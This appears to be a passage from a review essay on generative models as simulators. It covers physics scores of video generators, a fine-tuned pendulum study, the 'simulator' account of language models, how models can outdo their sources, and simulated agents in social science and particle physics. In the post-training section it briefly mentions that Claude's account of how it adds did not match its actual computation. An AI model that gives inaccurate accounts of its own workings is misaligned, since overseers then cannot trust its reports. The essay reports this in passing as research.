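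*StrucPhysVideo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares models from the Physics IQ leaderboard as it stood on 16 September 2026. Of these, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super had the highest score, 42.7%, and the best closed model, MiniMax H3 Max, scored 36.2%. Ma, Guo and colleagues report 45.5% for their own model. When the benchmark launched, the best score was 29.5%, for Google's VideoPoet, according to the project's website, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, but that score is on the original scale, and VideoPoet received several frames instead of one.

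Some of these differences have little to do with how much physics a model has learned. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports two scores for one version of the smaller Cosmos3-Nano, 36.0% with one set of prompts and 43.6% with an expanded set. That difference is more than twice the gap between Ma and colleagues' model and Cosmos3-Super. With the expanded prompts, the model scored 60.7% for where movement occurred but 33.6% for where and when it occurred. Training data also affect the scores. Ma and colleagues raised the score of a small Wan model from 24.8% to 31.0% by training it further on their own videos with ordinary captions. Captions that described the physical events in detail added another 2.2 points.

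### One recording and many possible futures

A more basic weakness of Physics-IQ is that it compares one generated video with one recording even when several outcomes are possible. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or one metre to the right. A faithful model shows each outcome half the time, so it matches the recording in half the cases and is two metres off in the others, for an average squared error of 2. A model that always leaves the ball on the ridge, where it never actually stays, has a squared error of 1 and gets the better score.

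*What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a video generator can score higher on a physics benchmark even as its videos get worse. Diffusion models normally remove noise in dozens of steps. When CogVideoX used two steps instead of 50, its videos blurred and stopped moving too early, but its Physics-IQ score rose from 0.301 to 0.356. With so few steps, a video stays closer to the average of all the possible videos.

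Comparing the areas of movement rewards a different kind of caution, which is to show no movement, because the benchmark counts two motionless frames as a perfect match. If a model's expected overlap is at most 0.3 when it shows movement, it scores better by showing none unless movement is at least 77% likely.

Li and Wang correct for this by generating two videos from the same frame and subtracting half the distance between them from their average distance to the recording. In the ridge example, using ordinary distance instead of squared distance, the faithful model and the motionless one both have an average error of 1 before the correction. Two samples from the faithful model are one metre apart on average, so its error falls to 0.5, while two samples from the motionless model are identical, so its error stays at 1. On a version of Physics-IQ corrected in this way, where higher scores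 are better, two-step sampling lowered the scores of all five tested models, including CogVideoX's from 0.737 to 0.607.

The corrected score measures how well a model predicts the range of possible futures, so it doesn't measure whether a particular video obeys physics. Li and Wang also scored the second real take as if it were a prediction, and it got 0.589, a lower score than any generator's, because it always predicts a single outcome. They tested the original scoring system, but Physics-IQ Verified also compares each generated video with one recording and probably has the same weakness.

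### Changing one object in a chain of events

Comparing a generated video with a recording tests the generator's output. To test how the generator responds to changes in a scene, researchers have to change something and know what should happen next. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off another, such as a rolling object hitting a second one and knocking it into a third. They made 2,832 variants by deleting, moving or resizing one object or changing its mass, and ran the simulator again for each.

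Nine open models first had to continue the original scenes from a single frame and a description of the starting conditions. The overlap between generated and correct movement averaged 0.194 for location alone and 0.043 when timing also had to match. The best model reached 0.312 and 0.080. These are raw overlaps, with no second take to show how high a good prediction could score, so they aren't comparable with Physics-IQ percentages. Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt made more of the right events occur but improved the movement itself much less.

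The models did poorly on two tests using 225 of the changed scenes. The first tested whether movement that depends on the changed object starts or stops as it does in the simulator, and the second tested whether all other movement stays the same. Removing a domino, for example, should leave the ones behind it standing and not affect a ball on the other side of the room.

This result is weaker evidence about causal knowledge than it seems. Most of the failures that Li, Xu and colleagues examined began with more basic errors, in which objects did not stay consistent or events never happened. If the first domino never falls in a model's video, the video can't show whether the model would have predicted the effect of removing the fifth.

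### A lamp in an earthquake

A fairer test of response needs a system that the generator can animate at all. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which includes both authors of the work on sampling steps, that system is a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. The shaking reaches the lamp only through the point where it hangs. After that, the lamp's own dynamics determine how it swings:

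θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ.

Here θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, u is the position of the ceiling, and each prime denotes a rate of change over time. L is the pendulum's effective length, ω is its natural frequency, and ζ is the damping, which is small.

The researchers simulated 5,206 training videos with this equation and used them to fine-tune six open video models. They froze the original weights and trained small additions to them. The training objective was flow matching, which, like diffusion, teaches a network to turn noise into data. It did not include the equation. The models received the first frame, the ceiling's movement and two numbers for the lamp's dimensions. They generated 12 seconds of video in two-second windows, each starting where the previous one ended. Before fine-tuning, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

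The best-known property of such a system is resonance. If we ignore damping and treat the lamp as a point, it moves 1/|1 − Ω²| times as far as the ceiling, where Ω is the frequency of the shaking divided by the lamp's natural frequency. At half the natural frequency, the lamp moves 1.33 times as far as the ceiling. Near the natural frequency it moves much farther than the ceiling, and at twice that frequency it moves a third as far. The formula holds for small swing angles θ, where sin θ is almost equal to θ.

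In larger swings, the lamp also rises noticeably at both ends because the rod keeps it on an arc, and each swing takes longer because gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly than a spring would. A one-metre pendulum takes about 2.01 seconds to swing back and forth from 10 degrees and about 2.15 seconds from 60 degrees. The table shows that these two effects account for very little of the movement in the training videos.

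| Property | Squared displacement in training, relative to the swing | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Rise along the arc | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Longer period for large swings | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

To test the period, Li and colleagues gave each model two seconds of a correct swing and let it continue without any shaking. Because a model could have copied the period from those two seconds, they repeated the test with a false history, in which the lamp ended in the same position but had swung with a period that did not depend on the size of the swing. The models still lengthened the period for larger swings almost as much as before.

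They also tested responses directly by halving, switching or stopping the shaking after six seconds, which never happened in the training videos. They counted a model as following a change if the error in the lamp's changed motion was less than half the size of the true change. Wan2.2, which had the lowest error overall, followed 60 of the 63 changes. Four other models followed between 53 and all 63, and the sixth, SANA, followed 27. These results are much stronger evidence that a model can respond to changes as the original process does than any of the scores for general-purpose generators.

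### Law, state and propagation

Despite these results, most of the models failed a test that looks easier. Each model received a single frame of a lamp at 60 degrees, with no shaking. A real lamp released from there would swing. In HunyuanVideo's videos the lamp stayed at that angle, as it did in every Helios video. Only Wan produced large swings with the right period, in three of four runs. When the lamp started at 10 or 20 degrees, all six models made it swing almost every time.

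Yet HunyuanVideo had passed the period test when given two seconds of correct motion. Li and colleagues therefore separate three abilities that an overall score combines: having learned the law, working out the current state from the input, and predicting how that state changes over time. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and velocity. Two seconds of video show both, but a still frame shows only the angle, so the model has to assume the velocity. In training, every lamp started at rest, so the models had never had to start from a still frame of a lamp held far to one side.

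Carrying the state from one two-second window to the next is a separate source of error. The model's only information about earlier motion comes from the frames it has just generated. Replacing these frames with correct ones removed 61–76% of the horizontal error after the first window. Freezing the correct history at its last frame, which kept the lamp's position but removed its motion, made the errors about ten times as large. Generating in shorter steps also made the swings die down faster, up to twice as fast in Wan. Damping in conventional simulators can also depend on the size of the time step.

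A video generator can fail a physics test because its input doesn't show how fast an object is moving, even if it would predict the right motion from a longer clip. This could happen in Physics-IQ tests of image-to-video models, which start from a single frame, if an object is already moving in that frame. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, three frames were enough to determine the velocity, so a lack of information can't explain the errors at unfamiliar speeds.

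### What the models had learned before

Kang and colleagues' models seemed to fall back on the nearest training case, but the fine-tuned models did not. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. Li and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated, from each generated swing, the pendulum length that would produce it. For Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios, the calculated length was in every case below the training range for the shorter lamp and above it for the longer one. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away from the tested lengths.

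The models took the length from the image. When Li and colleagues gave them the wrong dimensions for the lamp, the swings still matched the lamp in the image. When two or three objects of different lengths hung from the same ceiling, each swung at its own rate, although every training video had contained only one object. Wan also animated a real photograph of a lamp, which swung with roughly the right timing.

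The results probably differ from the earlier study's because these models had already learned from large collections of ordinary video. Li and colleagues trained two further networks on the same lamp videos without that earlier training. Both had only about half of Wan's error on test cases similar to the training data, and both lengthened the period of large swings when given a two-second history. But with an unfamiliar length, their swings went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for Wan. When the picture contained three lamps, both networks merged them into one in the centre. As with the orbit models, the network that was most accurate on familiar data had not learned the most general method. The comparison with the earlier study is not exact, because Kang and colleagues used different motions and ranges, but it makes their result weaker evidence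 about generators with broad training.

The setting is very narrow. The camera always faced the lamp from the side, most scenes had a plain black background, and the models received an exact record of the shaking. They had also been trained on thousands of videos of this one kind of motion, and couldn't produce it without that training. The study therefore shows that a video generator can learn a law from pixels, including parts that hardly affect the training error, but not that Wan or HunyuanVideo had learned the laws of pendulums from ordinary video before this training.

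### Physics that the output does not show

A researcher who tested HunyuanVideo only on still frames of a lamp at 60 degrees might have seen the lamp stay motionless and wrongly concluded that the model had learned nothing about gravity. Errors in the lamp's path can also make a model seem to have learned less than it has. In a version of Wan that learned three different systems, removing a small added component increased the error 4.5 times, mainly because the model then got the lamp's length wrong. The lamp still had the right resonance, arc and lengthening period for a pendulum of that length.

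These are still tests of behaviour. Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever form it takes inside the network. A model could pass by estimating an angle and a velocity and applying something like the equation, or by working directly on the pixels of recent frames. As in Rayworld, finding the lamp's velocity inside Wan with a probe would not settle which method the model uses. Researchers would also have to change that velocity inside the network and see whether the lamp swung accordingly, preferably starting from a still frame, which does not show velocity.

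Some errors do come from what the generator has learned. Li and colleagues also trained Wan on a block that rocks on a shaking floor and loses speed each time it hits the ground. In Wan's videos, the loss of speed was only 31% of the true value, and neither more sampling steps nor a correct history raised it to half. The network works on compressed video, but compression is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because correct videos kept their loss of speed almost exactly when the researchers compressed and decompressed them. The model learned the period of a swinging lamp much better, perhaps because the period affects every moment of the swing, whereas an impact is over in an instant.

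## Language models as simulators of writers and respondents

The lamp videos all came from a single equation, whereas a language model learns from text by millions of writers, who know different things, want different things and make different mistakes. If the model simulates something, it isn't obvious whether that is a person, a crowd or something else.

### A law of motion for text

Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that a trained language model is more like a law of physics than a person. The laws of motion apply equally to a thrown stone and the person who threw it. On this view, the network is a rule for how text continues, and the characters who seem to speak in the text behave according to that rule. Supporters call the network the simulator and the characters simulacra. The state of the simulation is the text so far, and each new token advances it by one step.

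Their argument starts from the first stage of training, next-token prediction, which rewards a network for matching the text whether the writer was telling the truth, lying or mistaken. Training therefore doesn't favour any one writer's goals. It also uses text that already exists, so the network's predictions don't affect what it has to predict later, and training doesn't reward it for steering a text towards something easier to predict. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly imagined an agent that pursues a goal, or an oracle that answers questions truthfully. A network trained to predict text can write as either, but this training doesn't make it an agent or an oracle in general.

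If a language model simulates the writers of its training text, its apparent knowledge should depend on the prompt. A prompt that reads like a careless student's exam should lead to wrong answers even if another prompt would lead to right ones, so a failed test shows only that the model failed with that prompt. In a story about two characters with opposite goals, the model will write both sides of their quarrel and drop both characters when the scene changes. A network that predicts weak chess players perfectly will play weak chess when the game so far looks like theirs, so a better model does not make every character cleverer.

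Supporters also offer a rule of thumb for base models, which have had only this first stage of training. One can guess what a base model will write by asking what kind of process probably produced the text so far, and what that process would write next. The rule fails when the model can't do what the process does. If a text looks like the output of a program that factors large numbers, the program would print the right factors next, but the model will probably print plausible but wrong ones.

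A closely related account describes a chatbot's conversation as role play, without assuming an actor behind the role who has separate views and aims. In a detective story, for example, a human author may choose the murderer before writing the first chapter and base the clues on that choice. An autoregressive model's only random choices are the tokens on the page. It can work out from the clues that the gardener is the likeliest murderer, but it can't have already picked the gardener at random without writing it down. If we stop the story before the last chapter and generate ten endings, the gardener might be guilty in six and the doctor in four. Like the networks trained on Mess3, the model has only an observer's probabilities for the answer that the human author already knows.

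People who call language models simulators make a claim about how the text develops, and leave open how the network computes each token. They compare a language model to a machine-learning weather forecaster, which relies on regularities in past weather. A conventional weather simulation instead divides the atmosphere into cells and applies physics to each one. The word "simulator" might lead a reader to assume that a language model similarly runs a copy of the writer's mind step by step, but supporters reject this reading.

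Critics reply that the claim then explains very little. Saying that a model wrote a sentence because it was simulating a person who would write that sentence hardly helps. Almost any system that works in steps has a state and a rule, including a chess engine that plays out possible games in its search. Supporters answer that the engine always plays to win, whereas a language model can continue a game in the style of whoever was playing, whether a grandmaster or a beginner. This difference is real, but it concerns how the two systems respond to their inputs. The simulator view describes a model's outputs and some of its responses, but not its mechanism.

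Some readers have nevertheless drawn conclusions from it that would need a claim about mechanism. One is that a model can never become more capable than the people it simulates.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

A hash function shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. The function turns any text into a short string of characters. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical general way to recover the text from the string. Suppose a writer makes up a password of ten random lower-case letters, computes its hash, and posts the hash followed by the password. This takes almost no effort. A model that predicts the page from left to right reaches the hash first, and must then predict the password from it.

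There are about 141 trillion possible passwords. A model that can't reverse the hash function can do no better than give each letter a probability of 1 in 26, for a total loss of about 47 bits. A model that could reverse it would have almost no loss, because the hash almost certainly matches only one of the passwords. If the writer had posted the password first, the model would only have to compute the hash, as the writer did. It is easy to write a program that generates typical pages like these, but predicting them token by token requires reversing the hash. Kearns and colleagues found a similar gap between generating examples and scoring them.

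Ordinary text contains milder versions of the problem. A scientist can run an experiment and type the result, but a model predicting that result has to forecast it. An author may work for a day on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. A tired writer misspells a word by accident, but a good predictor has to account for the correct spelling, how likely this writer is to get it wrong, and what the misspelling would be. A model that could reproduce all of a person's errors would not need to share that person's limitations.

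The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the people who wrote its data, but this does not show how far a real network will improve. Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors receives the opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A player who ignores the message and moves at random still wins a third of the rounds, so the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence of that player's skill. Similarly, a network of limited size will tend to learn whatever reduces its loss most efficiently. Hashes make up a tiny part of the web, so learning to reverse them would reduce the loss very little. The most efficient way to predict a writer's systematic errors may be to imitate whatever causes them.

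The argument does show that prediction and imitation can require different methods. The writer chose the password before computing the hash, so to predict the password, a model would have to recover it from the hash, which the writer never did. Such a model might well understand what produced the page, as Sutskever argues it must, but it would not be repeating that process.

### How a model can outplay its teachers

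A model can also surpass the people it learned from without solving any problem that they could not. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated below a set limit. It received the moves and the result as text, without ratings, rules or a picture of the board. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

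The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, while the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating. The first two models exceeded their players' ratings only at a low temperature, a setting for how a program chooses moves from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program chooses each move with the probability the model gives it. Close to 0, it nearly always chooses the most probable move.

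Suppose a game position has one good move and six bad ones. Every player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks a bad move at random, so each bad move comes up 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and samples at temperature 1 will also play the good move 40% of the time. Close to temperature 0, it will play the good move almost every time, because the mistakes are spread over six moves and each is less common than the good move. If instead the players share a weakness and all their mistakes are the same bad move, that move comes up 60% of the time, so the low-temperature model will almost always play it and do worse than every player.

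Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a model needs a low temperature to outscore the best player in its training data. They assume that the model fits its data perfectly and that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. The model's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score at temperature 1 is the average of their expected scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

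Voting also helps when players have different strengths. Suppose one player is perfect in openings but chooses among ten moves at random in endgames, and another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of openings and endgames, each player finds the right move 55% of the time. In their combined data, the right move has a probability of 55% in either kind of position and each wrong move has a probability of 5%, so a model that always picks the most probable move makes no mistakes.

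In real chess, most positions after about move 15 are new, so the model has not seen a group of players choose moves in them. The voting explanation therefore works only if the model treats similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it does, from a map of the model's internal representations. They also found that lowering the temperature helped mainly by greatly improving play in a small share of positions, and they link the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data.

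The chess models outplay the players whose games they were trained on because they are sampled at a low temperature, which changes the distribution of their games. At temperature 1, a perfectly trained model would make the players' mistakes as often as they do. Lowering the temperature makes the rare mistakes much less frequent.

### Combining what different writers know

A model trained on text can outdo the text's writers in other ways. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied these ways in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who write about fictional people and places. They invented the facts so that the model, a version of GPT-2, could not have learned them earlier.

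The first experiment tested voting. Each expert knew a random share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The most probable answer was usually correct because, on a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 disagreed among themselves. This is a favourable case because the researchers generated each expert's errors independently, whereas real people share many misconceptions.

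The second method works even when people share misconceptions, provided that they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that reproduces these proportions will score 90%, even at temperature 1. The chess proof does not apply because it assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the answer.

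For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both at temperature 1 only if the average of

(score of a − score of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b)

over the test questions is greater than zero. In the example, the product is 1 × 0.8 for questions about law and (−1) × (−0.8) for questions about codes, so the average is 0.8. In their experiments, the model could reach high accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

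A third method can answer questions that no single expert could. One expert might know which company employs a person, and another might know the city where that company is based. A model that stores both facts in a compatible form can work out where the person's employer is based. Abreu and colleagues argue that a network is likely to combine facts if doing so is simpler than memorising every combined answer. The same kind of bias towards simplicity helped recover hidden variables in the theorem about many tasks.

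The three methods show how a model could be more capable than any of its sources while learning only from what they wrote. They also complicate the idea of simulating a writer, because when a model combines two people's knowledge, the process it carries out does not correspond to any single person in the data.

### What post-training changes

Zhang and colleagues excluded post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Developers typically train the model on example conversations and then reward responses that people, or programs standing in for them, rate highly. The reward step trains the model to produce the preferred responses rather than to match the distribution of human text.

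On the simulator view, the helpful assistant is one more character, which post-training leads the model to produce in nearly every conversation. Asking who probably wrote the text so far is less useful for predicting this character than for predicting a base model's output, because nobody in the training data answers questions about tax, Python and Tolstoy in the same patient tone. Rewards also usually apply to a whole response, so training can reinforce a first sentence for its effect on the rest. The argument that training does not reward a model for steering the text therefore holds only for base models.

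It is less clear how deeply post-training changes the model. It might mostly select one of the characters that the base model could already write and adjust its manners. In that case, what the model learned about people would still be a good guide to the assistant's behaviour in new situations. Or post-training might build habits that no writer had, which would make the comparison with people misleading. Both could be true of different parts of one model. For example, Claude's explanation of how it adds sounded human but did not match its computation.

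Post-training can make it harder for researchers to use a model to imitate ordinary people. An assistant that has learned to be polite and balanced may imitate an angry voter poorly. Zhao and colleagues warn that hidden instructions and safety filters in commercial models can prevent simulated people from behaving in the ways a researcher wants to study. Companies can also change these models without notice, so the same experiment may give different results a month later.

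### Simulated people in social science

Social scientists have long used agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules and the researcher observes what happens to the group. Traditionally, the researcher writes the rules. For example, an agent might buy grain when the price and its own supply are both below set thresholds. With a language model, the researcher can instead describe a person in a prompt and let the model generate what that person would do. This allows a much wider range of behaviour, and researchers hope the model has learned from its training text how such people act.

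But the researcher no longer knows which rules the agents follow. If simulated users of a social network split into hostile groups, the model may have captured how people react to one another, or it may have reproduced the pattern described in the many articles about polarisation in its training data. The agents' arguments would be convincing in either case.

Some researchers also object to replacing human subjects at all. In work discussed by Zhao and colleagues, they argue that substitutes conflict with the aims of representing and including the people under study, since the generated answers don't come from those people's own experience. A model also preserves the attitudes of the period when its training text was written, so its answers may not reflect later changes of opinion.

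Zhao and colleagues designed their Mechanism Plausibility Scale to show what a simulation can contribute to an explanation. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | What the researchers provide | Example | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours | A demonstration or a place to explore |
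| 1 | A measurable target that the simulation reproduces | Language models that play strategic games against each other | Evidence that the simulation can produce a pattern |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, and a list of which parts of the simulation stand for which parts of the world | Schelling's model of segregation | An account of how the pattern could arise |
| 3 | Evidence that bears on the hypothesis and could count against it | A model of ancient settlement in Long House Valley | Support for a particular explanation |

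Schelling's simulated households move when too few of their neighbours are the same colour. Segregated neighbourhoods form even if each household has only a mild preference for similar neighbours. The model is at Level 2 because the strength of that preference is assumed rather than drawn from data. The Long House Valley model bases its harvests on evidence such as tree rings and soil analysis, and its households' size and food needs on studies of Puebloan peoples. It reproduces the fall in population and the eventual abandonment of the valley, which gives some support to the hypothesis that environmental change was the main cause.

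Simulating polarisation on a social network with language models illustrates each level. At Level 0, researchers let agents post and reply, and watch what happens. At Level 1, they define polarisation as a particular clustering of sentiment scores over time and show that it appears. The cause could still be the prompts, the pattern of friendships or the program that ranks posts. At Level 2, they propose that agents respond more to posts they already agree with, and that the ranking program amplifies this by promoting popular posts. They can then test this hypothesis by switching off the ranking program. At Level 3, they might take the agents' starting opinions from a survey, copy a real network's ranking method, and check whether reducing amplification lowers polarisation as it did in earlier studies of real users.

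Level 2 assumes that the network's output represents a particular kind of person, such as a retired farmer. The network computes probabilities for the next token, so this is the researcher's interpretation, and another researcher could interpret the same simulation differently. To defend the interpretation, the researcher needs evidence that the model has learned how retired farmers behave in the situation under study, and that evidence may not apply to other situations.

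Level Ω, above Level 3, is an imaginary simulation that describes every part of the mechanism and leaves no doubt that the description is right. No real simulation can reach it, partly because a test never checks a hypothesis alone. If the polarisation model fails, the fault could lie in the hypothesis, the survey, the ranking method or the language model.

The scale works better as a checklist than as a measurement. Two reviewers independently applied early versions to 15 papers, and their agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.207 in the first round. In the second, the reviewers rated the individual agents and the social outcome separately, and kappa rose to 0.503 for agents but only 0.255 for social outcomes. Agreement was low partly because almost any evidence could qualify a paper for Level 3, which also makes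 a simulation's level a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

### Believable agents and social outcomes

Many researchers test simulated people by asking whether they seem human. Zhao and colleagues cite a review of 35 papers, 22 of which relied mainly on "believability", as judged by people or other language models. Believability can be enough for a demonstration, but it is weak evidence about what a policy would do, because a judge who finds a conversation natural has not checked what causes the agents' behaviour or how a crowd of them would act.

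Zhao and colleagues found that many of the 15 papers they examined treated evidence about individual agents as evidence about the whole society. To support its simulation of how fake news spreads, one paper showed that agents could share news in keeping with their personalities and friendships. To support claims about how groups of people communicate, another showed that a program could accurately transcribe its agents' synthetic speech. In both cases the agents did what their designers intended, but this did not show that the group behaved like a real one.

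Simulated agents can write realistic messages and still produce the wrong social outcome, because a small error in how often they share a story can greatly change how far it spreads. Suppose everyone who shares a story shows it to ten new people, and each of them passes it on with probability 0.09. Each sharer then produces 0.9 new sharers on average, and the story dies out after about ten people have shared it, including the first. If the probability is 0.11, each sharer produces 1.1 new ones on average, and the story can keep spreading until it runs out of new people. A judge reading the agents' messages could not tell which of the two probabilities applied.

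Conversely, agents with clumsy dialogue might share stories at the right rate and give an accurate forecast of how far those stories spread. A researcher studying the spread of news should therefore compare the simulated spread with real data, and judge the quality of the dialogue separately.

### Prediction without a shared mechanism

That last example suggests a defence of simulated people: if a simulation predicts well, a company or government may not need it to work as people do. People accept the answers from Craver's slide rule even though schoolchildren multiply differently. Zhao and colleagues accept this defence where researchers can check the predictions against observed outcomes. They also grant that a Level 1 simulation could forecast polarisation on a platform similar to those where it has worked before.

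A simulation can be useful even when its predictions are wrong. In a year-long project, a university's emergency planners helped design simulations of crowds. The planners were sceptical of the predictions, but noticing what the simulations got wrong reminded them of things they knew but had not mentioned, such as the need for wheelchair ramps in an evacuation. They began to trust the simulations more after comparing them with a real graduation ceremony.

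The defence is harder to apply to a change that nobody has tried. Suppose two simulations both match a social network's current polarisation score of 60. In the first, the ranking program accounts for 40 points and users' original opinions for 20. In the second, users' opinions account for all 60. If the company stops ranking posts, the first simulation predicts a fall to 20 and the second predicts no change. As with the coins, the company could collect much more data under the current system without learning which simulation is right. Switching off the ranking program inside each simulation would show what causes polarisation in that simulation, but not in the real network.

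A good record on earlier interventions would be better evidence. If a simulation had correctly predicted the results of fifty changes to a social network, the company would have some reason to trust its prediction for a similar fifty-first, even without knowing how it worked. Those results would have to be absent from the language model's training text, since the model might otherwise recall a published answer. The changes tested would also have to resemble the planned one. Success at predicting how users react to a new button or a reworded warning would be weak evidence that the simulation could predict the effect of removing the ranking program altogether.

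To forecast the effect of a change unlike any in the record, researchers need evidence about the parts of the mechanism the forecast depends on. They could measure whether real users respond more to posts they agree with, and whether the ranking program promotes those posts. If both are true, the first simulation becomes more credible, though the measurements would not show that the effect is as large as 40 points.

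An explicit mechanism does not guarantee good advice, however. Zhao and colleagues discuss the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose over and over whether to cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that advice to its players might also serve national leaders. The philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova later observed that, despite more than 16,000 articles since 1960, the game had largely failed to explain the events that interest social scientists. Its rules are clear, but researchers still have to show that an arms race follows them. They would also have to show that the ranking program and the simulated users match what they are meant to simulate. A small trial with real users would test the company's plan more directly than either simulation.

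## When generated data can stand in for real data

Whether generated data can replace real data depends on what the user wants to learn. A company that runs a social network might want more answers to a survey question that some of its users have already answered. It might also want to predict how users would react to a change, or what would happen in conditions that nobody has experienced. To generate more survey answers, a model only needs to produce the same outputs as the real process. To predict the effect of a change, it must also respond to that change as the real process would. Good samples from familiar conditions are weak evidence that a model will be accurate in unfamiliar ones. Particle physicists and weather forecasters already use generative models and have measured how well the models serve each purpose.

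### Simulating particle detectors

To test a theory, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, compare the collisions they record with simulated ones. Most of the processor time goes to simulating the calorimeter, the part of a detector that measures a particle's energy by stopping it. A photon that enters the calorimeter sets off a shower of secondary particles, and the standard program, Geant4, tracks them through the material. In *Point-cloud generative models for fast calorimeter simulation across particles and geometries*, Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues (2026) estimate that simulating one collision takes 100 to 10,000 seconds of processor time. Physicists need about ten simulated collisions for each recorded one.

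The generator CaloClouds3 learned from 3 million photon showers simulated with Geant4. One network predicts the number and total energy of the deposits in each layer of the calorimeter. A diffusion model then places each deposit independently of the others. In a real shower, every secondary particle comes from an earlier one, so the generator leaves out the chain of events that Geant4 follows. On a single processor, it runs about 120 times as fast as Geant4.

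No generator matches Geant4 in every detail, so physicists need to decide how close a match they need. In *Jevons' Paradox and Fast Generative Simulation for HEP* (2026), the same group argue for comparing a generator with Geant4 only after reconstruction, the step in which software identifies particles from their energy deposits. They tested this with neutral pions, which decay into pairs of photons. The energies and masses of the reconstructed pions mostly agreed with Geant4's to within the statistical errors. A more accurate generator would therefore have no practical benefit for this reconstruction, though other analyses need their own tests.

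The generator's main limitation is that it has to learn from showers in each new calorimeter, whereas Geant4 can simulate one from its design. Buss and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate the need for these showers by first training a model on 10,000 varied, made-up calorimeters. They then trained it further on 1,000 Geant4 showers from a real design that differed from all of these. The resulting model's showers were about five times closer to Geant4's than those of a model trained on the 1,000 showers alone.

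### Whether generated samples can be worth more than the training data

A fast generator saves little if physicists can't usefully generate more showers than they trained it on. Many assumed extra samples would be worthless, because the network's only information about physics comes from its training data. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates examples while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

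In one study, researchers trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 100 points drawn from a distribution with two humps, made from bell curves centred at −4 and 4. They then divided the line into 10, 20 or 50 intervals of equal probability and measured how far the share of generated points in each interval was from the correct share. Ten thousand generated points matched the correct shares about as closely as a real sample of 150 to 500 points would. The gain was largest with 50 intervals, where the real points were spread most thinly.

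According to the textbook *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), the first 100 generated points carry as much information as the 100 training points, but the next 900 add only as much as another 100 real points would. Beyond some number, further points add nothing. In five dimensions, with 500 training points, Butter and colleagues found that the generated data carried almost four times as much information as the training data. When they divided the space into 7,776 cells, this rose to about 25 times, but reaching that level took more than 100,000 generated points.

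The gain comes from assuming that the true distribution is smooth. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example we can work out by hand. Suppose we have 1,000 points from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact 0. We want the probability of a value between 0 and 0.5, which is 0.19. If we count the points in that interval, our typical error will be about 0.012. If we instead estimate the mean and generate as many points as we like from a bell curve centred on it, the error falls to about 0.0015. We would need to count about 70,000 real points to do as well.

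This works only because we knew the shape of the curve. Suppose the data really come from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. The correct probability is then about 0.25, but the fitted bell curve still gives 0.19. Counting about 50 real points would typically get us that close, so the generated data are much less useful than the 1,000 points we started with. Whatever the shape, the generated points can't improve our estimate of the mean, because they centre on the estimate we already had.

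Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argue that generated data cannot contain more information about the underlying theory than the training data do. Suppose a physicist simulates top quarks with a mass of 173 GeV, and the sample happens to fit a mass of 175 GeV about as well. A generator trained on that sample can produce millions of events, but they won't distinguish the two masses any better than the sample does. The general proof is that training a generator on some data and using its output is one way of analysing those data, so it can't do better than the best possible analysis of them.

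This is consistent with the GAN experiment. Counting points in separate intervals is a poor analysis of smooth data because it ignores that neighbouring intervals usually have similar probabilities. Matchev and colleagues accept that a generator can improve a poor analysis. However, physicists often smooth their data during the analysis anyway, so when they use a generator, they fit a curve to samples from another fitted curve. This adds no information, and if they treat the generated events as real, the results look more certain than they are.

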